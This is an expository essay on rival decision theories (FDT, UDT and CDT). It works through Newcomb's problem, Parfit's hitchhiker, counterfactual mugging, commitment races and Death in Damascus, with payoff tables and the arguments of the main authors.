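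Yudkowsky stated the general rule in 2009: if the agent already knows something that depends on her output, she recomputes what it would have been had her output been different. Fiona has only inferred that her box is full. Whether she should reason the same way after *seeing* the money is a question about choosing from an earlier state of knowledge.

The reply shows that Fiona can believe the box is full and still leave the $1,000 without contradicting herself. But it only describes her way of imagining alternatives, and a reader who doesn't already accept it may want an argument for it.

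Part of the case against the objection requires no such acceptance. Fiona is confident that the box is full because she is confident that her final output is "one box". If she were inclined to exploit that confidence by switching, her final output would be "both boxes", the predictor would probably have foreseen it, and she would have no reason to think the box was full. Nobody can regularly become sure that the box is full and then switch when the predictor models the whole process. A causal theorist can agree with all of this, because it concerns only what accurate predictions imply about different kinds of agents.

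She can also say that it misses her point. She claims that Fiona, who is very probably standing in front of a full box, would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes. She never claimed to have a reliable way of collecting $1,001,000. Fiona can deny that she would be richer only by saying that the box would probably have been empty if she had taken both, and that is the "what if" on which they disagree.

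Yudkowsky and Soares defend it with an analogy. In their view, imagining that Fiona's act changes while her function's output stays the same is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. A causal theorist can reply that if this calculator had shown 3159, it would have malfunctioned, and all the others would still have shown 7336. Likewise, if Fiona's hand had reached for both boxes in spite of her reasoning, the forecast would have been the same and she would probably have left with $1,001,000. Fiona can fairly object that she is choosing what to conclude, not whether to malfunction, but a causal theorist will answer that her deliberate choice is also a physical event, and that she wants to know what this event would cause.

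Yudkowsky's 2009 post also has an argument that does not begin from Newcomb's problem, given in reply to the criticism that he had simply postulated the favoured result by letting every instance of a computation change together. Suppose someone has inspected two calculators completely but has not yet worked out 123 × 456. She expects them to show the same number, so her graph needs a variable for the unknown product, with arrows to both displays. This is a good reason for Fiona to draw her graph as she does while she is still reasoning. But the objection begins once Fiona knows how her reasoning will end. Any doubt she still has about her act is then mostly doubt about slips of the hand, and a slip would not empty the box. She has to keep using the graph for a supposition she now believes is false, and the calculator argument does not show that she may do so.

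Imagining that Fiona took both boxes also raises the question of whether her beliefs or desires would have been different. In *Why would you do that?*, Wolfgang Schwarz shows what goes wrong if an agent lets her motives vary along with her act. Someone who is afraid of heights sensibly stays away from the edge of a cliff. If she had gone to the edge, she presumably would not have been afraid, and she may well think it better to be there unafraid than to stay away in fear. On a theory that let her compare those two scenarios, she should then go to the edge.

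FDT avoids this result because Fiona holds her beliefs and aims fixed and changes only what depends on her output. The forecast depends on her output, while the fear would help determine that output. The distinction is principled, but it relies on the graph, and a causal theorist rejects the arrow from Fiona's output to the forecast as a guide to choice. The reply therefore gives someone undecided between the two theories little reason to accept FDT, and she has to rely on the argument from utility instead.

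### Choosing among decision functions

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT′, an agent asks which decision function would be best for her to have, and then copies it. Her actual function, d, is the search through the candidate functions, and d is not one of them. If it were, she would have to know the result of the search before finishing it in order to evaluate d.

Suppose candidate f₁ always takes one box and candidate f₂ always takes both. The predictor has modelled d. If the agent imagines f₁ or f₂ running in her own head but leaves the predictor's model of d unchanged, the chance of a full box is the same for both. Then f₂ gets $1,000 more, so she copies it, as CDT recommends. To get Fiona's values of $990,000 and $11,000, she must imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f₁, and then as if d behaved like f₂. But d has only one output here, so at least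 one of those suppositions is a counterpossible, as it is for Fiona.

She asks the question in order to choose, so it belongs to her present reasoning, even though it sounded like an assessment of various functions from outside. Only a designer who picks a function before the predictor arrives can ask it without using counterpossibles.

In 2009 Drescher suggested that the agent reflect more thoroughly on her own method. Under what he called metacircular decision theory, she would choose which facts to disregard when working out the consequences of a possible act. She would pick the selection that led to the best outcome, and repeat this until her answer stopped changing. Yudkowsky objected that she would already need a theory to judge what "leads to" the best outcome.

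Suppose she follows CDT and starts reflecting at 7 a.m. She will see that she does better using timeless decision theory wherever her new way of thinking can still physically affect a forecast. It cannot affect forecasts made before 7 a.m., so she will keep using CDT for those. She will approve of this mixture each time she reflects again. Drescher conceded that he had specified his proposal hastily and that it was too simplistic to be correct. If Yudkowsky is right, careful reflection alone will not lead a causal theorist and Fiona to agree, because each reflects by the standard she started with.

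### Where "this" reasoning begins and ends

The agent with a draft and a review can tell the two apart because the example labels them, but real deliberation has no such labels. Someone who faces Newcomb's problem may have read about it years ago, slept on it and argued about it with a friend. That argument could be part of the reasoning she is now concluding or a past event she remembers, and it is hard to say what would determine which it is.

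The economist Robin Hanson posed a more general version of the problem. He argued that an agent cannot decide what to do by thinking about the program she runs, because "there is no unique program that corresponds to any physical object". Any object can be divided into a program and its data in a great many ways. At one extreme, the program is the laws of physics, which every object runs, and the data are the arrangement of the object's particles. At the other extreme, each distinct physical state is its own program, with no data. An agent who is told to choose as though she controlled her program's output should therefore choose as though she controlled everything if her program is the laws of physics, but nothing beyond her exact physical state if that state is her program.

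Less extreme descriptions can also lead to opposite advice. Suppose the other player in a prisoner's dilemma has the same rule of reasoning as the agent but different memories. If the agent's program is the rule alone, both players are running it. Provided the memories don't affect the result, she should cooperate and get $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. If her program includes her memories, only she is running it. The other player's choice then stays fixed when she varies her own, so she gains $1,000 by defecting.

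Yudkowsky replied that "this computation" in his formula refers to the formula itself, not to the agent's whole brain. He also said that the agent doesn't have to decide which computation she is. When a calculator shows 6 after someone types 3 + 3, one observer may take this as a fact about addition and another as a fact about an arrangement of transistors. Both can draw conclusions about a second calculator, and their conclusions will be compatible if they reason soundly. He asked for a case in which it matters which computation an agent thinks she is. A reader offered a prisoner's dilemma between players whose programs are not quite identical, but added that he would not need to know which computation he was if he knew how to infer his opponent's decision from his own. Yudkowsky answered that anyone watching two other agents would also need to know how to infer one's decision from the other's,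 so the problem belongs to the general theory of reasoning about unknown mathematical facts.

This seems right but incomplete. The agent with the draft and the review needed to know only which part of her reasoning the forecast followed, not whether she had carried out one piece of reasoning or two. But the general theory does not exist, and Yudkowsky described his decision theory as having a "magic module" in its place. Exact twins can manage without the theory, but for players who are merely similar, the question "how should this reasoning conclude?" has no definite answer until somebody can say when two processes count as the same function.

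Other readers of Hanson's post tried to draw the line between program and data directly. One proposed that a decision theory should take the division as given, as it already does with an agent's prior credences and utilities. Another would let the division vary with the problem, so that the program is whatever the agent fully controls and can hold constant across all the situations in question, and everything else is data. Someone planning how a company should deal with a market can treat the whole company as the program. If office politics matter, the program is only herself, and if she is worried about procrastinating, it is only a part of her mind. This second proposal fits the way people talk, but it requires a prior judgement about what the agent controls, which is what Fiona and the causal theorist disagree about.

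A follower of CDT also needs a boundary on what she counts as her own choice. One reader pointed out that a prisoner could identify with both players and list all four combinations of choices as her options. Nobody does, and CDT can simply explain that her decision causes her own action and not the other prisoner's. Fiona can't use that explanation, because she already lets her output settle things it doesn't cause.

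Some critics think the problem is that an agent regards herself as an algorithm at all. In a later discussion on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a participant objects that people who do so are making a substantive claim about what they are, beyond their particular physical existence, rather than just taking a more general perspective, and that they need to argue for this claim.

Drescher had suggested in his reply to Yudkowsky that the claim is optional. An agent can think of herself as an abstract computation and ask what that computation brings about. Or she can think of herself as one of several physical individuals who carry out the computation, and ask what would be true if she acted differently, in a sense of "if" that lets the others' acts vary with hers. Drescher considered these two ways of expressing the same theory. An agent who prefers the second description doesn't have to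 explain why she is an algorithm, but she still has to defend that sense of "if" and say which individuals carry out the computation with her.

Humans at best approximate Yudkowsky's formula, because they get tired, skip steps and are swayed by the last thing they heard. He admitted that he did not know whether in a person's case "this computation" should refer to the formula or to the person's approximation of it, which may have a different output. A predictor has to model the approximation to be right about a particular person.

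## The view that an agent should settle a whole policy without using what it has learned

Fiona can believe that the opaque box is full and still leave the $1,000 behind, but so far she has only inferred this. Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box *on seeing both boxes full*. If Fiona sees the million, followers of CDT and EDT would take both boxes in her place, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she should still leave the $1,000.

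Their answer is an instance of *updatelessness*, which Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, describes as choosing the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning what one now knows. An updateless agent compares policies from that earlier standpoint and then follows the best one. A policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, so she still uses what she observes to determine which act her policy prescribes. But she does not use it to rule out possibilities when she judges how good the policy is.

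### Two full boxes

If the predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the four possible policies have these values:

| On seeing the second box full | On seeing it empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

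Fiona's formula has her set one output at a time, and the output in question is the one for "full". Let q be the chance that she would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty. Then her two options are worth:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(The paper misprints the second value.) Taking one box is far better whatever q is.

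Fiona gets this result because of how FDT's formula treats x, her observation. The formulas for CDT and EDT condition the expected value on OBS = x, so an agent who sees a full box averages only over cases in which it is full. In FDT's formula, x appears only in the name of the variable that she sets. Fiona learns from seeing the million which output she is choosing, but she still counts the cases in which the box is empty.

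Schwarz objects that FDT treats what the agent knows as irrelevant. She knows the million is there because she can see it, but FDT's recommendation depends on what the box would contain if FDT recommended something else.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubts of this kind with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which many people's intuitions favour the updateless choice. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a follower of CDT has nothing to gain by paying, and a follower of EDT would think it bad news to be $1,000 poorer. If they can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

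If being left in the desert is worth $0 and rescue is worth $1,000,000, an agent who would pay gets 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 on average, and one who wouldn't gets 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Each figure is $1,000 less than the matching policy yields with the transparent boxes, assuming the agent takes both boxes when the second is empty. The difference is the same for both policies because the hitchhiker starts with the $1,000 and may give it up, while the agent at the boxes starts without it and may take it. In both problems, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent will forgo $1,000 after receiving it.

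Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who would pay the driver should also leave the $1,000 in its box. They suspect that people judge the cases differently because one description emphasizes visible money and the other emphasizes death, and because refusing to pay also betrays a rescuer. The last explanation also helps their critics, because if people approve of paying only because the hitchhiker owes the money, their approval is no evidence about what serves her own aims.

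Two further arguments don't rely on intuitions about the driver. The first is that followers of CDT and EDT would commit to one-boxing if they knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes. The second is that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold. She takes both boxes if she can see them, and expects $11,000. Blindfolded, she takes one box, as in the ordinary problem, and expects $990,000, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her if the predictor allows for it. Economists commonly hold that a rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. Fiona never expects this, because whether or not she looks, she acts as she would have committed to act.

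### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's theory, which forum writers later named updateless decision theory (UDT), makes this way of choosing fully general. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, S is the decision algorithm, X its memories and sensory data, and Y its output. The designer gives S a list of programs, each describing one way the whole world might run. S also has a utility function over the programs' execution histories, which record everything that happens as they run.

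S looks through the programs for places where its output on X makes a difference. It then picks the Y that maximises

the sum, over every combination E of execution histories, of P_Y(E) × U(E)

P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y on input X. These probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for a theory he did not have of how to reason about unproved mathematical facts.

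S keeps its original probabilities for all worlds, whereas ordinary updating would discard every world that conflicts with X and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If a world never calls S with input X and does not otherwise depend on the answer, it adds the same amount to the value of every Y, so S can ignore it. The result is often the same as with updating. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, from which someone draws one ball after another while S states the probability that the next will be red. Under a standard scoring rule, S does best by returning the proportion of red balls among those left. That is 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red and 5/9 if it was white, so to an observer S seems to have learned from the first draw.

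The results differ when a world that conflicts with X still depends on what S would do given X. Vladimir Nesov devised the standard example, counterfactual mugging. Omega, the forum's usual name for an honest and very accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 when asked. In Dai's program, Omega asks on heads, and the agent starts with $100.

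| | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S("heads") = "give $100" | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| S("heads") = "refuse" | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The prediction need not be very accurate. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability r if the agent would pay and with probability s if she would refuse. Paying is worth $50 + $5,000r, and refusing is worth $100 + $5,000s, so paying is better whenever r exceeds s by more than one percentage point.

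An agent who updates on heads sees that paying leaves her with $0 and refusing leaves her with $100, so she refuses. Before the toss, she would have wanted to be someone who pays. The forum's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this reversal dynamic inconsistency, like that of a person who sets an alarm at night and keeps pressing snooze in the morning. But the snoozer usually ends up worse off by her own standards, while the agent who refuses Omega keeps $100. Someone who pays Omega after heads gets nothing for it, then or later, whereas a hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is the kind of agent who pays.

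A commenter under Dai's post tried to explain the idea without equations by saying that S should do what its creator would want. Given enough time, the creator could have written a giant table with the best output for every input, and S should return the entry for X. The entry for "heads" would be "give $100", since the creator would have filled in the table before the toss. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

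FDT and UDT are closely related, and Dai accepts that FDT could be classed as a version of UDT. In a comment on Stastny's post, he explained that he nevertheless declined to co-author the FDT paper because FDT relies on counterpossibles. He thinks it may be enough to condition on logical facts as EDT conditions on ordinary ones.

### From one output to a whole map

In Dai's first version, now called UDT1, S chooses the best output for the input it has received. Dai assumed that these separate choices would together form the best policy. In 2010 he reported an apparent counterexample, which the later series *UDT1.01* quotes.

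Omega copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each sees her own number and chooses A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. Both copies run the same decision procedure, S. To evaluate returning A on input 1, copy 1 needs to know what S would then return on input 2. If S would also return A, then by symmetry a choice of B would be matched by B, and both options are worth nothing. If S would instead return the opposite option on input 2, both options are worth $10, and copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way about her own number and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

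Dai's repair, UDT1.1, is to put the input aside, choose a complete map from inputs to outputs, and only then look up the output for the input. There are four maps:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie for best. Since both copies run the same program, they break the tie in the same way, and if they settle on the second row, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the new rule as follows:

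EU(f) = the sum, over every E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a map, and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best map, f*, and on input X returns f*(X). She can calculate f* once, before any input arrives, and use it for every input she receives.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer a version of FDT that searches over policies. They present the simpler formula because the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. The repair works for the copies because they share a program and want the same thing. But agents with different programs may break ties differently, and if they also want different things, they may disagree about which map is best.

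### When the coin is a mathematical fact

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a digit of pi, which, unlike a coin toss, could not have come out differently. Omega reports that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks the agent for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have paid her $10,000, provided that she would have handed over the $100 given an even digit. An agent who has not worked out the digit should give each case a probability of about one half. To her, paying is worth $4,950 more on average than refusing, the same as with the coin.

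It is less clear what Omega is predicting. The next digit is 5, so Omega has to find out whether the agent would have paid if that digit had been even. It can't simply run her reasoning, because she might compute the digit and find that it is odd. In Nesov's account, Omega instead finds the step in her program that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "no", and runs the altered program. If her rule was to pay only when the digit is odd, the altered program doesn't pay, and she doesn't get the $10,000.

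One commenter asked whether Nesov would also pay if Omega used the number 0 in place of the digit. The commenter also denied that there is any objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, because the answer would depend on how Omega chose to operate. There is an objective answer, the commenter said, to what the program would do if it were *told* that the digit was odd, because one can run it on that message. Nesov replied that knowledge of a remote digit enters an agent's reasoning at one point, where Omega can find and change it. Knowledge of whether 1 is even is present throughout that reasoning, so the operation would be much harder, but he thought it was the same kind of operation. He also pointed out that the position of the digit can serve as the coin. An agent who doesn't know which position Omega will ask about faces an ordinary chance event.

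A later post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, reaches an uncomfortable result without any surgery. An AI that cannot compute the millionth digit of pi must write a program to face Omega in its place, and the program will have all the computing power it needs. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. Deciding that it should pay is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits at all will accept. If it wants its later choices to agree with this one, it must keep a fixed "logical prior" and go on paying even once the answer is as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

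### How long to think before choosing a policy

An updateless agent can choose as if she had not seen the result of a coin toss. Calculation is harder to set aside, because she needs it to choose a policy at all. If she fixes her policy after a minute's thought, she misses nearly everything she would have learned by thinking longer. If she thinks for a year first, her policy will be better in most respects, but she may work out the digit along the way, after which she will see no reason to accept the bet. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) starts from the view that an agent who can't compute the logical coin should agree to pay, but the same agent may be able to compute it later.

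One compromise is early policy selection. The agent thinks briefly, then uses her rough beliefs to choose a policy that can depend on the results of later calculations as well as on later observations. A policy might be "pay Omega whatever the digit turns out to be, and on medical questions do whatever my best later reasoning supports". She then thinks for as long as she likes. Her early self doesn't have to know any medicine, only that later knowledge of it will help. But she has to sort problems into those where more knowledge helps and those where it hurts before she understands them well.

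Demski (2024), in *In defense of open minded UDT*, argues that a permanently fixed prior is still unattractive. He imagines Omega returning every week with the same digit. Under the usual assumptions, an agent who follows UDT pays $100 each time, forever, for the sake of a world she has long known to be contradictory. He also worries that a broad prior will give some weight to worlds in which powerful lizards reward agents for updating. An ordinary learner can find out that she doesn't live in such a world and ignore the lizards. An updateless agent never lowers the weight of those worlds, so the prospect of a reward in them may govern what she does in this one. One reader replied that a reasonable prior would give the lizards almost no weight, and that an ordinary Bayesian has a similar problem if her prior favours a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples.

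Participants in the discussion of Demski's essay proposed several compromises. Demski suggests accepting Omega's offer a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, to get part of the benefit without sacrificing too much in any one world. Another participant would keep the prior fixed for physical facts but learn about logical ones, and so would pay in the coin case but presumably not in the digit case. A third recalls that open-minded updatelessness originally meant revising the prior only when one becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to set priors. Others doubt that any general rule can work. They argue that in a single decision the agent either uses a piece of knowledge or doesn't, and that the formalism gives her no way to tell in advance which updates are safe, since someone could punish her for any of them. Demski accepts this for a single decision, but says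 his proposal concerns a long series of them.

When several agents choose policies early, they may also race to commit first. Suppose Ann and Bob can divide $100. Each names a demand, and if the demands total more than $100, both get nothing. Ann settles on $90 without considering what Bob will do. If Bob works this out before settling on anything, his best reply is $10. He would have done better to fix his own demand first and keep it whatever he learned about Ann. So each has a reason to commit after as little thought as possible, and if both demand $90, they get nothing. Forum writers call this a commitment race. An agent who chooses late but ignores what she knows about the other has in effect committed early, because the time of the choice matters less than what she allows herself to take into account.

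A participant in the same discussion concludes that a commitment is bad if it doesn't allow for later rounds of coordination with other commitments. For example, Ann could demand $90 unless Bob's policy is as stubborn as hers, in which case they split the money evenly. That helps if Bob's policy is equally flexible and each can find out the other's policy.

### Paying for a possibility known to be unreal

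When Omega asks for the $100, the agent knows that the coin has landed and that the world in which Omega pays $10,000 does not exist. It is hard to see why she should care how well her policy would have done there. Stastny, who is sympathetic to UDT, concedes that the updateless choice is, to a first approximation, bad by definition from the agent's current perspective. He therefore asks what could motivate someone who isn't already updateless to act as if she were, and considers four answers.

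The first is that she committed herself earlier. Someone who follows CDT or EDT can foresee problems like Omega's and resolve, once and for all, to follow the policy she judges best at that time. Stastny calls the resulting agent "Son of CDT" or "Son of EDT". This needs no unusual assumptions, but it covers only facts that she learned after the resolution. If Omega approaches her before she resolves, she has no reason to pay. The two agents can differ if Omega made its prediction before the resolution and asks for the money afterwards. Son of CDT refuses because the resolution can't have caused the prediction, while Son of EDT may pay because the resolution is evidence of what Omega predicted.

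*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a related defence. It stops presenting such choices as conclusions of decision theory and instead describes the payer as cooperating with her past self, much as people keep promises. This makes paying look less absurd, but it leaves open why she owes her past self anything. It is also an odd description of an agent who met Omega before she had thought about any of this.

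She might instead care about the other world for its own sake, perhaps because she believes it exists somewhere. Paying is then an ordinary sacrifice for a large benefit elsewhere. This reason applies even to someone who never had a chance to commit, but not to an orthodox follower of CDT, because her payment has no effect in the other world. It also fails in the case involving the digit of pi. Stastny finds it nonsensical to have preferences about worlds in which a known mathematical truth is false.

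A third reply is that she may be wrong about which world she is in. Omega might predict her by running a simulation of her after tails and showing it heads. If so, an agent who sees heads could be the real one or the simulated one. If each has a probability of one half and she cares only about the real agent's money, paying loses $100 in one case and wins $10,000 in the other. The expected gain is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. Even a follower of CDT can accept this calculation. But the reply requires Omega to mislead the simulation about the coin, and Omega was supposed to be honest. It also assumes that Omega simulates her in enough detail and keeps her aims the same. Omega could simulate someone who reasons as she does but wants staplers where she wants paperclips, and that simulated agent would have no reason to help her.

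The last answer is to adopt UDT outright, on the ground that every alternative goes wrong somewhere. Stastny is most drawn to a version of this argument. Theories that update need rules for how an agent should reason from her own existence and her particular position, and he regards those rules as dubious and exploitable. UDT avoids them, but it still needs a prior, which someone has to choose. He also doesn't think that an agent who refuses to pay for the digit is obviously losing. She can say that she already knows the generous world is impossible, so she wins by keeping her money.

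He concludes that there may be no compelling reason to be updateless about logical facts that one knew from the start. A reader answered with an analogy to trade. One agent knows that a digit is odd, a second has not worked it out, and a hypothetical third "knows" that it is even. The first has no reason to bargain directly with the third, who can't exist. But the second must take both of the others seriously, and the first has reason to cooperate with the second, who may be her own earlier self. The first therefore has an indirect reason to consider the third's interests. This explains how an agent could sensibly agree to pay for the sake of an impossible case. It doesn't give an agent who has always known the digit a reason to pay, unless she has some other reason to deal with agents who don't know it.

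UDT's defenders can also argue that it is stable. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski treats a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. He looks for *tiling* theorems, which state conditions under which an agent would choose successors that decide as it does. CDT fails this test, and UDT seems designed to pass it. But Demski acknowledges in his essay on open-minded UDT that he knows of no tiling theorem for UDT, so its stability is a conjecture.

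One participant in the discussion of that essay thinks the conjecture is probably false for versions of UDT that use evidential conditioning. An agent's choice today may be correlated with different things from her choice tomorrow, so today she may not want her later self to act on the later correlations. For example, a person's decision to program an AI to take some action is correlated with other people's decisions, but the AI's decision whether to take it a thousand years later may be correlated with those of other superintelligences. Demski replied that any such theorem will need assumptions, and that the natural one here is that what happens depends only on an agent's policy and not on how she arrived at it. His critic agreed that this would probably defeat the counterexample, but thought it a large assumption to make about real agents.

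## The view that an agent chooses an act and takes its past as fixed

Carl, who follows CDT, thinks Fiona tries to decide too much. She chooses an output that also appears in a predictor's model, and when she is updateless, she chooses for situations she already knows she isn't in. Carl only chooses what to do here and now. The prediction is a past event, and it doesn't depend on him even though he doesn't know what it was.

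An agent who takes his past as fixed can still answer the question "How should this reasoning conclude?" He reasons in order to find the best act, so his reasoning should conclude with whichever act is best, and the question adds nothing to asking which act that is. In Newcomb's problem, it would have been useful, before the prediction, to be someone whose reasoning would lead him to take one box. He can't change the prediction now, so he takes both boxes.

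### Dominance

An act *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The argument from dominance works only when the agent's act doesn't influence which state holds. The student who told himself that he would pass or fail whether or not he studied overlooked the effect of studying on whether he would pass. Taking both boxes, by contrast, has no effect on whether the opaque box is full, and it pays $1,000 more in either case.

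Schwarz, in his blog posts on decision theory, describes two ways of supporting the argument. The first is a principle he calls Could-Have-Done-Better, which forbids an act if the agent knows it would leave her worse off than some alternative she can identify. Someone who takes one box knows that she would do better by taking both. The second involves an imaginary friend who has looked inside the opaque box. The friend would tell the agent to take both boxes whatever she saw there, and the agent knows this even though she has no such friend.

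Fiona can reply that if she were inclined to follow such advice, the predictor would probably have left her box empty. But the friend may be looking at a full box, in which case Fiona has to ignore someone who knows more than she does and wants her to be rich. She accepts the same consequence when both boxes are transparent.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whether one act dominates another depends on how one imagines the alternatives. If one defined dominance by conditioning on acts, as EDT does, refusing to smoke would "dominate" smoking in the lesion case. They also say that Carl imagines something impossible, since he imagines his physical act changing while the output of his decision function stays the same.

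Schwarz denies this last charge in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 post based on his referee's report on their paper. When Carl supposes that he takes one box, he also supposes that his decision function returned "one box", and leaves only the prediction unchanged. The predictor is wrong 1% of the time, so Carl is imagining an ordinary mistake. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) defends Carl similarly, arguing that CDT doesn't hold the initial conditions of the universe fixed, so Carl never has to imagine that they determine one act while he performs another.

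This seems a good answer if the predictor is fallible. If Carl knows that she is perfect, he has to imagine her predicting him wrongly, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider the basic flaw in his reasoning. He can reply that a predictor who never errs could still have erred.

But if Carl does not hold the initial conditions fixed, he needs to say which parts of the past he does hold fixed. Schwarz describes a puzzle about an agent who has strong evidence for a statement that gives the complete, deterministic laws of nature and the exact initial state of the universe. She must affirm or deny the statement, and she wants only to speak truly. Intuitively, she should affirm it. But if the statement is true and entails that she affirms it, then it would have been false if she had denied it, so her denial would also have been true. If it is true and entails that she denies it, she speaks falsely,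 but she would also have spoken falsely by affirming it, because it would then have been false. This comparison gives her no reason to prefer either option. A causal theorist can avoid the result by allowing the imagined case to depart slightly from the actual laws, but then Carl is imagining a violation of physics.

### When expecting an act makes it look worse

Carl's reasoning has its own kind of self-reference. What he expects to do is evidence about what someone predicted, and that prediction can affect which act is best. This makes no difference in the box problem, because taking both boxes is better however likely the box is to be full. It matters a great deal in Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper took from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting because he had always planned to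 meet the man there.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death works from an appointment book that lists people, days and places. He predicts perfectly where each person will be. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to Carl, and fleeing costs him $1,000.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Carl stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Carl flees to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

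Neither act dominates the other. Let s be Carl's credence that he will stay. He knows that Death predicts perfectly, so s is also his credence that Death will be in Damascus. He holds this fixed when he compares his acts:

Staying: (1 − s) × $1,000,000

Fleeing: s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

| Carl's credence that he will stay | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $899,000 |
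| 50.05% | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| 10% | $900,000 | $99,000 |

If he expects to stay, he would rather flee, and if he expects to flee, he would rather stay. The two values are equal when s is 0.5005. This is slightly above one half because staying is otherwise better, so Death has to be slightly more likely to be in Damascus to offset that advantage.

Richard Jeffrey's idea of *ratifiability* makes the difficulty precise. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent when she supposes that she has finally decided on it. Jeffrey separated deciding from performing, so that an agent could suppose she had decided on one act and ask how well she would do by performing another. He meant this as an amendment to EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that it can make a follower of EDT take both boxes. If she supposes that she has decided on one box, the opaque box is full with probability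 0.99, so taking both is worth $991,000 and taking one is worth $990,000. If she supposes that she has decided on both, the probability is 0.01, and the values are $11,000 and $10,000. Taking both is worth more in either case, so it is the only ratifiable act.

Schwarz thinks causal theorists should accept ratifiability as a condition too. In the Damascus case, neither act meets it. A decision to stay would mean that Death is in Damascus and that fleeing is worth $999,000 more, while a decision to flee would mean that staying is worth $1,001,000 more.

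One response is to treat deliberation as a process of repeated revision. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) applies this approach to Death in Damascus and cites a 1982 discussion by Brian Skyrms, which includes a problem of the same form about a "mean demon". Carl starts with some credence that he will stay, works out the values of his acts, and raises his credence in whichever looks better. The new credence changes what he believes about Death, so he calculates again. If he starts at 90%, fleeing looks better and he revises downwards, while from 10% he revises upwards. With small enough steps he approaches 50.05% from either side and stops there, because the two acts then look equally good. If he instead becomes certain of the better-looking act each time, he switches between the two cities indefinitely.

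*Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* names Frank Arntzenius, James Joyce and Armendt as the main defenders of this approach. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, both Arntzenius and Joyce would have Carl deliberate until he reaches the balance point. He could then let a source of pseudorandom numbers choose, staying 50.05% of the time and fleeing 49.95% of the time. Death can predict these numbers even though Carl can't, so Carl dies in either city. The trips to Aleppo also cost him about $500 on average. Fiona compares only the outcomes in which Death finds her, so she stays at home and saves the $1,000.

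The procedure requires Carl to have credences about an act he is still choosing, which some philosophers think he cannot have. It also doesn't always settle. Schwarz notes that in some problems no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable, and he admits he isn't sure what to say about them.

### A coin that Death cannot predict

A causal theorist may accept Carl's death calmly, since Death is unbeatable. But Yudkowsky and Soares then offer Carl a truly random coin for $1. Even Death can't predict how it will land, so if Carl lets it choose his city, he has a 50% chance of surviving. They adapt the case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper *Dicing with Death*. The coin sends Carl to Aleppo half the time, so it is worth

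0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499

The coin is worth this much wherever Death is. But at the balance point Carl values each city at $499,500, so he won't pay a dollar for the coin. (Yudkowsky and Soares put the balance value at $500,500, because they count the $1,000 saved by staying as a gain.) He would refuse it at any other credence too, because the values of the two cities always average $499,500 and the better city is worth at least that. He then picks a city and dies there, as he knew he would.

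Soares and Levinstein conclude that CDT's "dependency hypotheses", the ways Carl thinks outcomes might depend on his acts, are "systematically impoverished" because Death's location does not vary with Carl's choice in any of them.

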